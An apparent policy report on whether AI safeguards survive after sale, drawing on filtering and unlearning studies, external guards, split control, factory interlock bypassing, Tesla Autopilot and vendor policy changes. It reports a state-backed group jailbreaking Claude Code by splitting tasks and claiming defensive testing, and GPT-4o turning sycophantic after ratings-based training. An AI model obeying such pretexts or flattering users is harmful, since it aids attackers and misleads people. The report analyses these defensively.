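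Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, looked for a way to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

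In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, this took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, so it might grow further in larger models. The largest model also lost slightly more knowledge of biology than it did under filtering alone.

Two million tokens is still only about as much text as fifteen novels. The figure isn't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery. In both cases, though, retraining would cost a determined attacker with the right data a modest amount. Filtering should work better against a customer whose incentives have only drifted from the vendor's. A hospital annoyed by a model's refusals may switch off a setting, but it is unlikely to collect papers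 on bioweapons and retrain the model on them.

### Putting the limit in a separate component

When a model's task requires knowledge and authority that it could use to do harm, a designer can add a guard that checks its decisions before they take effect. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check their output from outside while the system runs. They think making opaque models trustworthy from within is an intractable problem.

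At the water company, the model would send each proposed dose to a small conventional program on another computer. The program compares the dose with a fixed range, with the previous dose and with a reading from its own sensor. If the dose passes, the program forwards it to the pump. Otherwise it keeps the last safe dose and alerts the engineer. The check doesn't depend on why the model chose the dose. Engineers can also test a program this simple far more thoroughly than they can test the model.

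The guard has to be truly separate from the model, because if both read the same faulty sensor, both will be wrong. ISO 12100 cautions that programmable safety devices give people new ways to defeat them when the design doesn't restrict access to the software. So the model's account should not be able to edit the guard, and a routine update to the model should not be able to replace the guard.

A guard can check only what somebody can specify. A safe range for chlorine is easy to write down, but there is no similar range for a fair ranking of job applicants. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is hard to define for general-purpose assistants, and expect that checking them will often require more AI. The checker might then miss the same errors as the model, so they want it to be of a different kind. Their two-page position paper reports no experiments. The Therac machines provide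 better evidence that an independent guard can stop an error the designers never found.

Even a good guard mainly protects against the model. The water company owns the computer on which it runs and can unplug it.

### Authority that expires

When an engineer stops reviewing doses, the dosing system normally keeps running with the same authority. A designer can change this by making that authority expire unless someone renews it.

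Suppose the system needs a digital licence, valid for 30 days, to change doses by itself. An outside inspector signs the next licence after checking a sample of the engineer's reviews. The guard verifies the signature and the date. If no new licence arrives, the system can still recommend doses, but a person has to apply them. If checks stopped on a random day, the system could keep changing doses by itself for 15 days on average and 30 at most.

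If losing automatic dosing would cost the water company more than the $30,000 a year it gains by dropping the review, the company would keep the engineer at work, and nobody would have to sue or fine it.

The result depends on who renews. An inspector who signs without looking provides no protection. If the vendor signs, it can demand a higher fee each month, which is the hold-up problem again, and if it goes bankrupt, it stops signing. Whether the system should then stop or carry on depends on what the public needs from it. The customer could also set back the clock on its own computer, so the guard needs a clock or counter that the customer can't alter.

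### Rules enforced by hardware

Special hardware might stop a computer's owner from deleting the guard or changing the clock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes security systems of this kind for the chips used in advanced AI.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box that holds the AI chip and a small supervisor processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor can keep the chip within agreed limits, which might cover the amount of computation, the model's design or the size of the training dataset. It can also prove what the chip is doing without exposing private data, a more ambitious form of attestation. The supervisor could require a valid licence too, which would make authority that expires much harder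 to fake.

Manufacturers could build the supervisor into new chips or add it to existing equipment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both routes, along with secure enclosures and an interlock-based design. None of these is a finished product, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the modules "conceptual". A customer would have the device in its own building for years, which would severely test any claim that nobody can open it.

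A further limitation for the water company is that a supervisor on the chip deals with computation and cannot determine how much chlorine the town's water needs. It could allow the approved model to run only with the approved guard, which would check the dose. But a small dosing model might run on an ordinary processor that has no supervisor, so the proposal fits large models in data centres better.

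Somebody also has to decide which rules the supervisor enforces. If the vendor decides alone, the hardware simply makes vendor control harder to escape.

### Splitting control among several parties

Under split control, a safeguard can change only if several independent parties agree. The guard at the waterworks might accept a new chlorine limit only with digital signatures from two of three parties: the vendor, the customer and an independent body such as a public health laboratory.

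Suppose that in any year the vendor would wrongly agree to remove a safeguard with probability 0.1, the customer with probability 0.2 and the independent body with probability 0.05. If they decide independently, the chance that at least two agree is

(0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.033

The first three terms cover the cases in which exactly two parties agree, and the last covers all three. The result is about a sixth of the customer's figure of 0.2. Over ten years at the same odds, the chance of a wrongful removal would be 29%, compared with 89% if the customer decided alone.

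But the vendor and customer probably won't decide independently. The same fall in demand for safety can affect both, and the customer can pay the vendor to agree, as the water company could when it wanted to drop the engineer's review. If the vendor agrees in 80% of the cases in which the customer wants removal, both will favor removal with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the two-of-three rule will allow removal at least that often. The vendor's own probability of agreeing to removal must then also be at least 0.16, rather than the original 0.1.

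The table below compares four rules. The column for a compliant vendor assumes that the vendor agrees in 80% of the customer's cases and in no others, while the independent body still decides on its own. The last column covers a safeguard that needs to change, and assumes that the vendor would agree with probability 0.9, the customer with 0.95, and the independent body, which is slower and more cautious, with 0.7.

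| Who must agree | Wrongful removal, independent decisions | Wrongful removal, compliant vendor | Needed change goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer alone | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.95 |
| Any two of the three | 0.033 | 0.162 | 0.95 |
| Independent body and one other | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.60 |

The two-of-three rule gives strong protection only while the vendor judges independently. If the vendor starts to follow the customer, the rule offers little more protection than the customer alone. Requiring the independent body's consent keeps the risk at or below that body's own figure of 0.05, however closely the two firms cooperate. The body's independence is therefore the most valuable part of the arrangement. If the customer paid the body's fees and the body came to agree in half of the customer's cases, the risk would rise to at least 0.1.

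The stricter rules block more of the changes that ought to happen. Split control also governs only formal changes. An engineer can stop reading the alarms, or the vendor can stop fixing faults, without needing anyone's signature.

### When the safeguard is wrong

Nobody can correct a safeguard that can't be removed. After a flood contaminates the reservoir, the town may need more chlorine than the small pump can deliver. A model that lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses may be less useful to a laboratory developing a vaccine. The people who set a permanent limit may also have made a mistake.

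Rigid safeguards can make a system less safe as well as less useful. ISO 12100 tells designers to consider any incentive users have to bypass a protective measure, for instance because it slows production or is hard to use. Workers who disable an interlock for one awkward job may leave it disabled for all the others.

How rigid a safeguard is depends on who wants to change it. Restoring one protein model's knowledge of viruses costs $80, which a vaccine laboratory can afford as easily as an attacker can. A hospital that has neither the data nor the staff to retrain a model has to do without whatever the developer left out.

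*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes another option, in which developers keep the hazardous sentences in the training data but put a special marker before each one. The model then learns to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. A vendor that hosts the model could add the marker only for approved scientists. With open weights, presumably anyone who discovered the marker could type it, so the safeguard would again depend on whoever holds the model being trustworthy. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the training data and giving trusted users a separate database of the missing knowledge. This restores legitimate access through filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when it is supplied.

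For other safeguards, designers can provide an emergency procedure, an expiry date or a right of appeal. The case for each rests more on reasoning than on trials with AI systems.

When a need can't wait, an emergency procedure could let the engineer at the waterworks exceed the guard's limit at once after entering a reason. The old limit would return after 24 hours, and the public health laboratory would receive an automatic notice. This avoids the call to the vendor that the Pentagon objected to. But emergencies could become routine. If the engineer declares three in a year, the procedure is probably working, but if there are 200, either the limit is wrong or the staff are ignoring it, and the laboratory should find out which. Review afterwards doesn't help when the damage is irreversible, so an exception that could kill people should need a second person's consent beforehand.

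Expiry dates help remove outdated rules, but a safeguard that lapses through neglect leaves the system with more power, whereas lapsed authority leaves it with less. A customer that wanted to be rid of a limit could delay the renewal talks until the date passed. It would be safer for the date to trigger a compulsory review, with the old limit staying in force until the parties agree on a new one.

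An appeal is slower than an emergency procedure, but it can fix a bad rule permanently. The water company would show the independent body its flood records and ask for a higher limit. A researcher could ask for access to filtered material in the same way. Residents should be able to appeal too, since they may want a stricter limit that neither firm has reason to request. The body would need money, technical staff and a deadline for its decisions, or the customer would declare emergencies while waiting.

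These replies still leave room for a few limits that nobody can lift quickly. The waterworks could fit a pump just large enough for the worst flood its engineers can foresee, and let the guard keep everyday doses well below the pump's maximum. In an emergency, the engineer could then override the guard but could not exceed the pump's capacity. If the engineers had misjudged the worst flood, the company would have to install a bigger pump, which might take days when the town needed higher doses immediately.

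## Whether customers leave safeguards in place

Separate guards, expiring licences and split control cost money and make it harder to correct a wrong limit. They are hard to justify if customers mostly keep the safeguards they bought. In that case a contract and a clear manual might be enough, and legal action could deal with the few customers who ignored them.

There is little evidence on AI customers, so it is best to start with factories and cars, where investigators have spent years studying what people do with safeguards after the sale.

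### Disabled guards in German factories

Many machines have an interlock, a device that stops the dangerous parts from running while a guard is open. In the early 2000s, inspectors from Germany's statutory accident insurers reported more and more serious accidents on machines whose guards someone had deliberately disabled. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) tried to find out how common this was and why people did it. They couldn't learn this from accident statistics because the forms had no code for a disabled guard.

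The researchers could not inspect every workplace, since the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms, so they ran two surveys in 2004. According to the full report, available from the insurers' umbrella body DGUV, 940 people answered the general survey. About 65% were inspectors or workplace safety specialists, and the rest were managers and other staff on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37% of the protective devices on machines were disabled, permanently or some of the time. The safety specialists employed by the firms estimated just under a third.

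The 37% is therefore an average of opinions, not a count, although later summaries tend to present it as a finding about the machines. Inspectors may overestimate because they remember the bad workshops, while a firm's own specialist has some reason to underestimate. But even if the true figure was half as high, nearly one device in five would have been out of action at least part of the time.

For the second survey, inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire whenever they found a disabled guard or somebody pointed one out. The 202 questionnaires can't be used to estimate how common the practice was, but they give a good deal of detail about how it happened. Disabling a guard took 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of the cases needed no special tool or key. Most of the machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old machinery wasn't the explanation.

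In the general survey, 43% of the reasons people gave, unprompted, for disabling guards concerned saving time, pressure to perform or raising output. When inspectors asked the machine operators what they gained by it, 23% mentioned faster work and 12% a better view of the process. Where staff had disabled a guard for automatic running or for setting up the machine, 30% to 40% of the machines had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. In 69% of the cases where people disabled a guard for one task, it was still off when the machine went back to automatic running.

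Operators rated the danger of disabled safeguards at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while the inspectors rated it at 4.2. The researchers attribute the gap to familiarity, because people who work on such a machine every day and usually see nothing go wrong come to think of it as harmless. Nearly 60% of the firms tolerated disabling safeguards. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own maintenance or installation staff had shown the customer how to do it, and in ten the machine came with a means of doing it, such as a spare key or a code.

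Between 2020 and 2022 the insurers' research institute surveyed another 839 people, mostly safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports an estimate that 27% of machines had a disabled safeguard, 17% some of the time and 10% permanently. In woodworking and metalworking the estimate was 40%, which is high given that regulators and insurers had been warning the industry about the problem since 2006. This survey asked about machines instead of individual devices and recruited people through trade fairs and social media, so comparing its results with the earlier survey's can't show a trend. Most respondents thought that disabling safeguards had become less common over ten years.

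In the later survey, where managers tolerated disabled guards, respondents put the share of affected machines at 33%, compared with 23% elsewhere, and were twice as likely to report an accident from the practice. Managers' tolerance may be partly a result of disabled guards as well as a cause, because a firm with awkward machines will have more disabled guards and probably more managers who have given up objecting.

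A machine operator who disables a guard risks injuring his own hand. Someone who skims an AI system's ranking of job applicants faces no such risk, so AI customers might be less likely to leave safeguards in place. However, software can log the removal of a safeguard, while a guard switch bypassed with a bent piece of metal leaves no such record.

### Looking for the motive at the design stage

People also disabled some types of safeguard more often than others. In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, but only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in and otherwise don't interfere with the work. People seem to remove safeguards largely because the safeguards make their work harder, and a designer can often predict how much harder.

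ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, now requires designers to try to reduce the motivation to defeat them. Its third edition, published in September 2024, has a chapter on this. The final draft of that edition defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with "readily available objects" such as coins, adhesive tape and string, that bypasses the device or stops it working. The German institute developed the method for assessing the motive, and users can work through it with *MaSeM*, a free web tool from DGUV.

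The designer begins by listing every task people will do inside the guarded area, including occasional ones such as setting up, clearing a blockage or measuring a part. The designer then fills in a table, which is reproduced in *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster by the equipment maker Pilz. For each task, the designer records whether the machine's operating mode permits it and whether anyone can do it without defeating the guard. The designer then rates the benefit to a worker of defeating the guard as none, minor or substantial, for example in speed, precision, visibility or physical effort.

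According to DGUV's *A new app* (2018), even a minor gain from bypassing a guard indicates an incentive to do so. If a task is impossible with the guard working, or no operating mode permits it, the machine isn't safe, however small the other gains are.

The designer must then try to remove the incentive, perhaps by adding a slow-speed mode for setting up or a window where the operator needs to see. The standard calls for making the device harder to defeat only if an incentive remains, for instance by hiding the switch or giving it a unique code. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, on the previous edition, complains that people drafting the revision were putting most of their effort into this last step. It argues that making devices harder to defeat only moves the problem elsewhere. Fortress sells interlocks, so it had no obvious commercial reason to play down the value of tougher ones.

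The same exercise works reasonably well on paper for the water company's dosing system. The entries below are invented.

| Task | What the safeguard costs the staff | Possible without bypassing it? | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking 300 small dose changes a day | Hours of reading | Only with more staff | Group similar changes; send unusual ones to the engineer first |
| Calibrating a sensor | False readings make the guard reject good doses | No | Calibration mode with a fixed, safe dose |
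| Answering an alarm at night | The alert gives no reason, so someone must drive to the works | Yes, slowly | Show recent sensor readings with the alert |
| Testing a new model version | The guard blocks unusual test doses | No | Test copy that isn't connected to the pump |

If a safeguard has no calibration mode, someone will eventually switch it off to calibrate a sensor and forget to switch it back on. A vendor could learn this in an afternoon by talking to the people who maintain the sensors.

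The incentive in the first row is harder to remove. Good design makes review quicker, but an engineer who reads the changes will always take longer than one who doesn't, so some incentive to skip review remains. The method also assumes the designer knows the tasks. Customers keep finding new uses for a general-purpose AI model after they buy it, so a list of tasks drawn up before the sale would soon be out of date. The institute says users can assess a machine already in service, and for AI that would probably have to be routine.

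### Tesla drivers who stopped watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot is the fullest example of an automated system sold on the condition that a person supervises it. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but Tesla told drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over, and the car had a monitoring system meant to enforce that instruction.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Its report closing the investigation, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), set aside about half because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not involved in a relevant way. In 145 of the remaining 467 crashes, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 211, which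 killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard.

According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. In a separate check of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

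These drivers had met Tesla's own monitoring criteria, which were a poor indicator of whether a driver was paying attention. NHTSA also thought the design encouraged people to disengage from driving. Autopilot resisted when the driver tried to steer and switched its own steering off if the driver persisted. The rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" suggested more ability than the system had. Compared with other manufacturers, Tesla combined permissive automation with weak checks on the driver, and NHTSA called the result "foreseeable misuse".

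We can't use the crash files to estimate what share of Tesla drivers stopped watching, because the files cover only drivers who crashed. NHTSA couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla received automatic data mostly on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. The evidence shows that supervision failed often enough to kill people and that the failures followed a pattern, but not whether most drivers were careful most of the time.

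In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, and acknowledged that the controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and tighter checks. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the cars had received the update, a rate few mechanical recalls could match. That figure does not measure whether drivers were attentive.

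In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, too few to show that the recall failed, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. It also says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. In the regulator's tests, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), an updated car with its cabin camera covered began its warnings no differently from a car without the update, so a driver could apparently undo that improvement by covering the camera.

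### How a jury divided the blame

A jury considered the question of supervision in the case of Naibel Benavides Leon. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it. Benavides, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

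In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom rejected that argument in February 2026 and let the verdict stand.

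The final sum may be lower because Tesla claims that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If the limit applies to the $42.6 million, the total would fall from about $243 million to about $170 million. Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, when business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. They objected to any legal duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

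The jury put most of the blame on McGee rather than Tesla, which seems right, since he was looking for his phone while driving at 62 mph. But Benavides was standing by the road and had agreed to none of Tesla's terms. A car that detected that McGee had stopped watching the road might have protected her, which a better division of blame afterwards would not have done.

Drivers also have a stronger reason to supervise than almost any customer of an AI system, because their lives depend on it. If some drivers stop watching anyway, an office reviewer with a long queue and no personal risk is unlikely to be more reliable.

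### When people check the work of AI

An engineer with 300 dose changes to review in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, assuming no breaks or other duties. If the job leaves only two hours a day for review, the time falls to 24 seconds. The vendor and the customer can both do this calculation before the sale and predict that the review will become nominal.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The software was fairly simple, but many AI vendors now recommend the same arrangement, in which software suggests a decision and a qualified person makes it.

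More recent evidence on AI supports the same conclusion, though most of it is less direct. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Self-reports can be inaccurate, but few people have a reason to claim this habit falsely.

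In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model to help prepare the report, which cited academic work that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The firm's business depends on its expertise, so it presumably intended someone to check the references, but an academic outside the firm found the errors.

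Human review can also get worse even when reviewers are making an effort. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so another change at the clinics may have caused the drop. If using AI did reduce the doctors' skill, human review could become a weaker safeguard even if a customer kept every reviewer.

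Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), which has the most detailed figures from ordinary use, examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving everything to watching for trouble, rather than drifting away from supervision, and this may be a better use of their attention. It is riskier at a waterworks, where people may drink unsafe water before anyone intervenes, than in programming, where mistakes can usually be undone. The figures also come from the vendor and don't establish whether the interruptions came in time.

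### Broken policies and altered models

Most of what the public knows about violations of usage policies comes from vendors' reports on the offenders they caught. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in attacks on about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked innocent and told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive tests. Anthropic hosts the model, so it could investigate and ban the accounts, though only after some of the break-ins. In the Azure case, by contrast, Microsoft learned from a newspaper what its customer was storing.

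Such reports can't establish how often ordinary companies break the rules, because vendors are most likely to notice and publicise spectacular abuse. An employer that quietly ranks applicants with a chatbot sold for other purposes will rarely appear in them. The Melbourne survey offers a hint, since nearly half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their company's policies. People who ignore rules from an employer who can dismiss them may pay little attention to a vendor's rules, which they have probably never read.

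With an open-weight model, the customer can also train away the model's refusals. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), identified more than 8,000 publicly available collections of model files that people had modified to weaken the models' safety training. The 20 modified models he tested complied with an average of 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unmodified models.

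Publication of a modified file doesn't mean that a hospital or bank is using it, and many of the published files are variants of the same few models. Some modifications also have respectable purposes. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, that it had retrained to discuss subjects the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Few people outside China would call that the loss of a safeguard. The modified files show that trained-in refusals last only until the holder of the model decides to remove them or somebody else shares a version without them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but against fewer harms.

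### Ignorance, convenience and hostile intent

An operator who doesn't know that a colleague has disabled the guard needs information. In the German study, 5% of operators were in this position, and many more underestimated the danger. Training, a warning light or a display of how many doses went through unread could help them, and none of these costs much. These measures would have done little for operators who knowingly worked without the guard because they wanted to finish the batch.

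Convenience explains most of the disabled guards that investigators found in the factories, and probably much nominal review of AI output. The remedy is to remove the inconvenience that leads people to drop the safeguard, as ISO 14119 recommends, and to have managers who won't accept the shortcut. Making removal take some effort or leave a record also helps, since most of the disabled guards had taken little work to disable and were easy to restore before an inspection. If a vendor adds stronger locks without reducing a busy engineer's queue, the engineer still has a reason to find a way around them.

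Training material won't stop a customer who intends harm, so the safeguard has to work without that customer's help, for instance through hosting with strict access control. Legal rules on foreseeable misuse still matter, because they may make a vendor liable for not having planned for it. Hostile intent was rare in the factories, where only 3% of operators even saw disabling a guard as a sporting challenge.

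Some people remove a safeguard because they think it is wrong. Nearly a third of the operators regarded the guard as harassment and said the machine didn't need one. Perplexity had a similar objection to DeepSeek's refusals. Such customers need a way to appeal, and some of their appeals should succeed.

This evidence suggests that contracts and instructions aren't enough, at least when a safeguard slows people down every day. But it doesn't support treating every customer as an attacker. Tamper-proof hardware would be expensive, and it wouldn't get an overwhelmed engineer to read 300 alerts a day.

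### Data that would settle the question

To learn how many customers leave AI safeguards in place, researchers would need to choose deployments at random and check whether each safeguard still works. If they checked 300 and found every safeguard working, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of customers had dropped theirs. Counting incidents wouldn't show how many customers had done so, for the same reason that crash files couldn't show how many Tesla drivers were watching the road. Asking safety managers for estimates would be cheaper, but would repeat the main weakness of the German surveys.

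Human review needs a different test, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" leaves the same record whether or not he has read anything. The water company could plant a few wrong doses among the real ones each week, with the guard holding back any that the engineer approved. The share he caught would directly measure how well the review worked. The company could also record the length of the queue at the time, how long the system had been in use, and the engineer's explanation for each miss, which it would need to tell whether he needed training or a shorter queue.

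If engineers at many waterworks still caught 95% of the planted errors three years after the sale, in busy weeks as well as quiet ones, a contract that required review would look good enough for this kind of work. If the rate instead fell from 90% to 40% when the review queue doubled, the vendor would have to limit the queue or stop counting the engineer as a safeguard.

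## Whether vendors keep supporting safeguards

An engineer who catches 95% of the planted errors still depends on the vendor for the model's behaviour, for repairs and for warnings about faults at other waterworks. If the vendor loses interest in this work, the customer can do little and may not notice for some time. Most of the evidence on vendors comes from cases that reached the news. They show how support ends but not how often, because vendors that keep fixing faults rarely get reported.

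### Commitments that vendors loosened

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It called for stricter safeguards when a model reached certain capability levels, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

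Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this wasn't enough to prove them dangerous, and a laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Governments had also done less than the company hoped, and some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

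By the company's own account, the part about competitors is incentive drift. Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already running, including filters against chemical and biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025 and found affordable. It dropped a promise about safeguards it had not yet needed to build and might never have been able to pay for.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. They have a strong case, because a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when the company would lose by stopping. In Anthropic's defence, it could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it changed the policy openly instead. The new version also requires a published report on the models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders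 now get more information but a weaker promise, since the company calls its new safety targets public goals, not hard commitments. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

In January 2024, OpenAI loosened a restriction on its customers, who had no reason to complain about being allowed to do more. *The Intercept* noticed that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare" from the prohibited uses in its usage policy, although the policy still banned using the service to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer, more general rules, and that the old wording might have blocked work it supported, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency.

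For years, software from the Chinese drone maker DJI stopped its drones from taking off or flying in restricted zones around places such as major airports. In January 2025, DJI replaced those zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot could dismiss. Under the machinery standard ISO 12100, this is a step down from a guard to a warning. The change came as a software update, so it reached drones that people already owned.

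DJI argued that US regulators had never required such zones, that pilots were responsible for where they flew, and that the zones had delayed legitimate flights, including some by emergency services. It had made a similar change in several European countries a year earlier. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected, saying there was substantial evidence that the automatic limits had helped aviation safety. Most drone owners probably welcomed the change or didn't care, but it removed a protection for people in aircraft, who were not DJI's customers.

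### A model trained to please

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and sometimes encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained in a follow-up post that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and OpenAI thought the ratings had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But results from the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

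Part of the trouble here was that the vendor paid close attention to what users liked. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. A vendor that follows its customers' ratings may therefore weaken a safeguard they dislike, and commercial pressure won't necessarily make the vendor restore it.

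The quick withdrawal is still evidence in favour of hosting. The fault was public and affected many people, and OpenAI could reverse it centrally. A bias in only one employer's ranking of job applicants would have attracted much less attention.

### Products that lost their support

Second Sight, a California company, made a retinal implant that gave some blind people crude artificial vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small processor the patient wore, which passed signals to electrodes in the eye. In 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* reported that more than 350 people had received the company's implants. Second Sight had stopped making the retinal device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020 when it nearly ran out of money. Patients whose equipment broke then had to look for parts themselves.

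The patients' interest in support had not changed, and they could hardly switch to a rival because the device was inside their eyes. Second Sight seems to have meant well when it sold the implants. It later merged with another company, but a maker can keep a promise to support a device for life only if it lasts that long.

A software vendor can stop supporting a customer even when the vendor's business is doing well. SpaceX bought Cursor, an AI coding tool, for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it said was the longest the contract allowed.

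OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, pointing out that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that another of his companies, xAI, had violated them. On this account, withdrawing the service was itself a safeguard. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the withdrawal commercially, saying that OpenAI turned access to its models into a competitive weapon and strengthened its own coding tool, Codex. OpenAI may have had both motives, and the notice would have looked the same with either.

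European law offered Cursor's users little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider but don't cover a provider's decision to stop serving them.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal also covers Astra, the advanced model OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their output. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that hardly anything is known about those protections, and reports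 speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing. If the original worry was that SpaceX would break the rules, outsiders cannot judge whether the new terms address it.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

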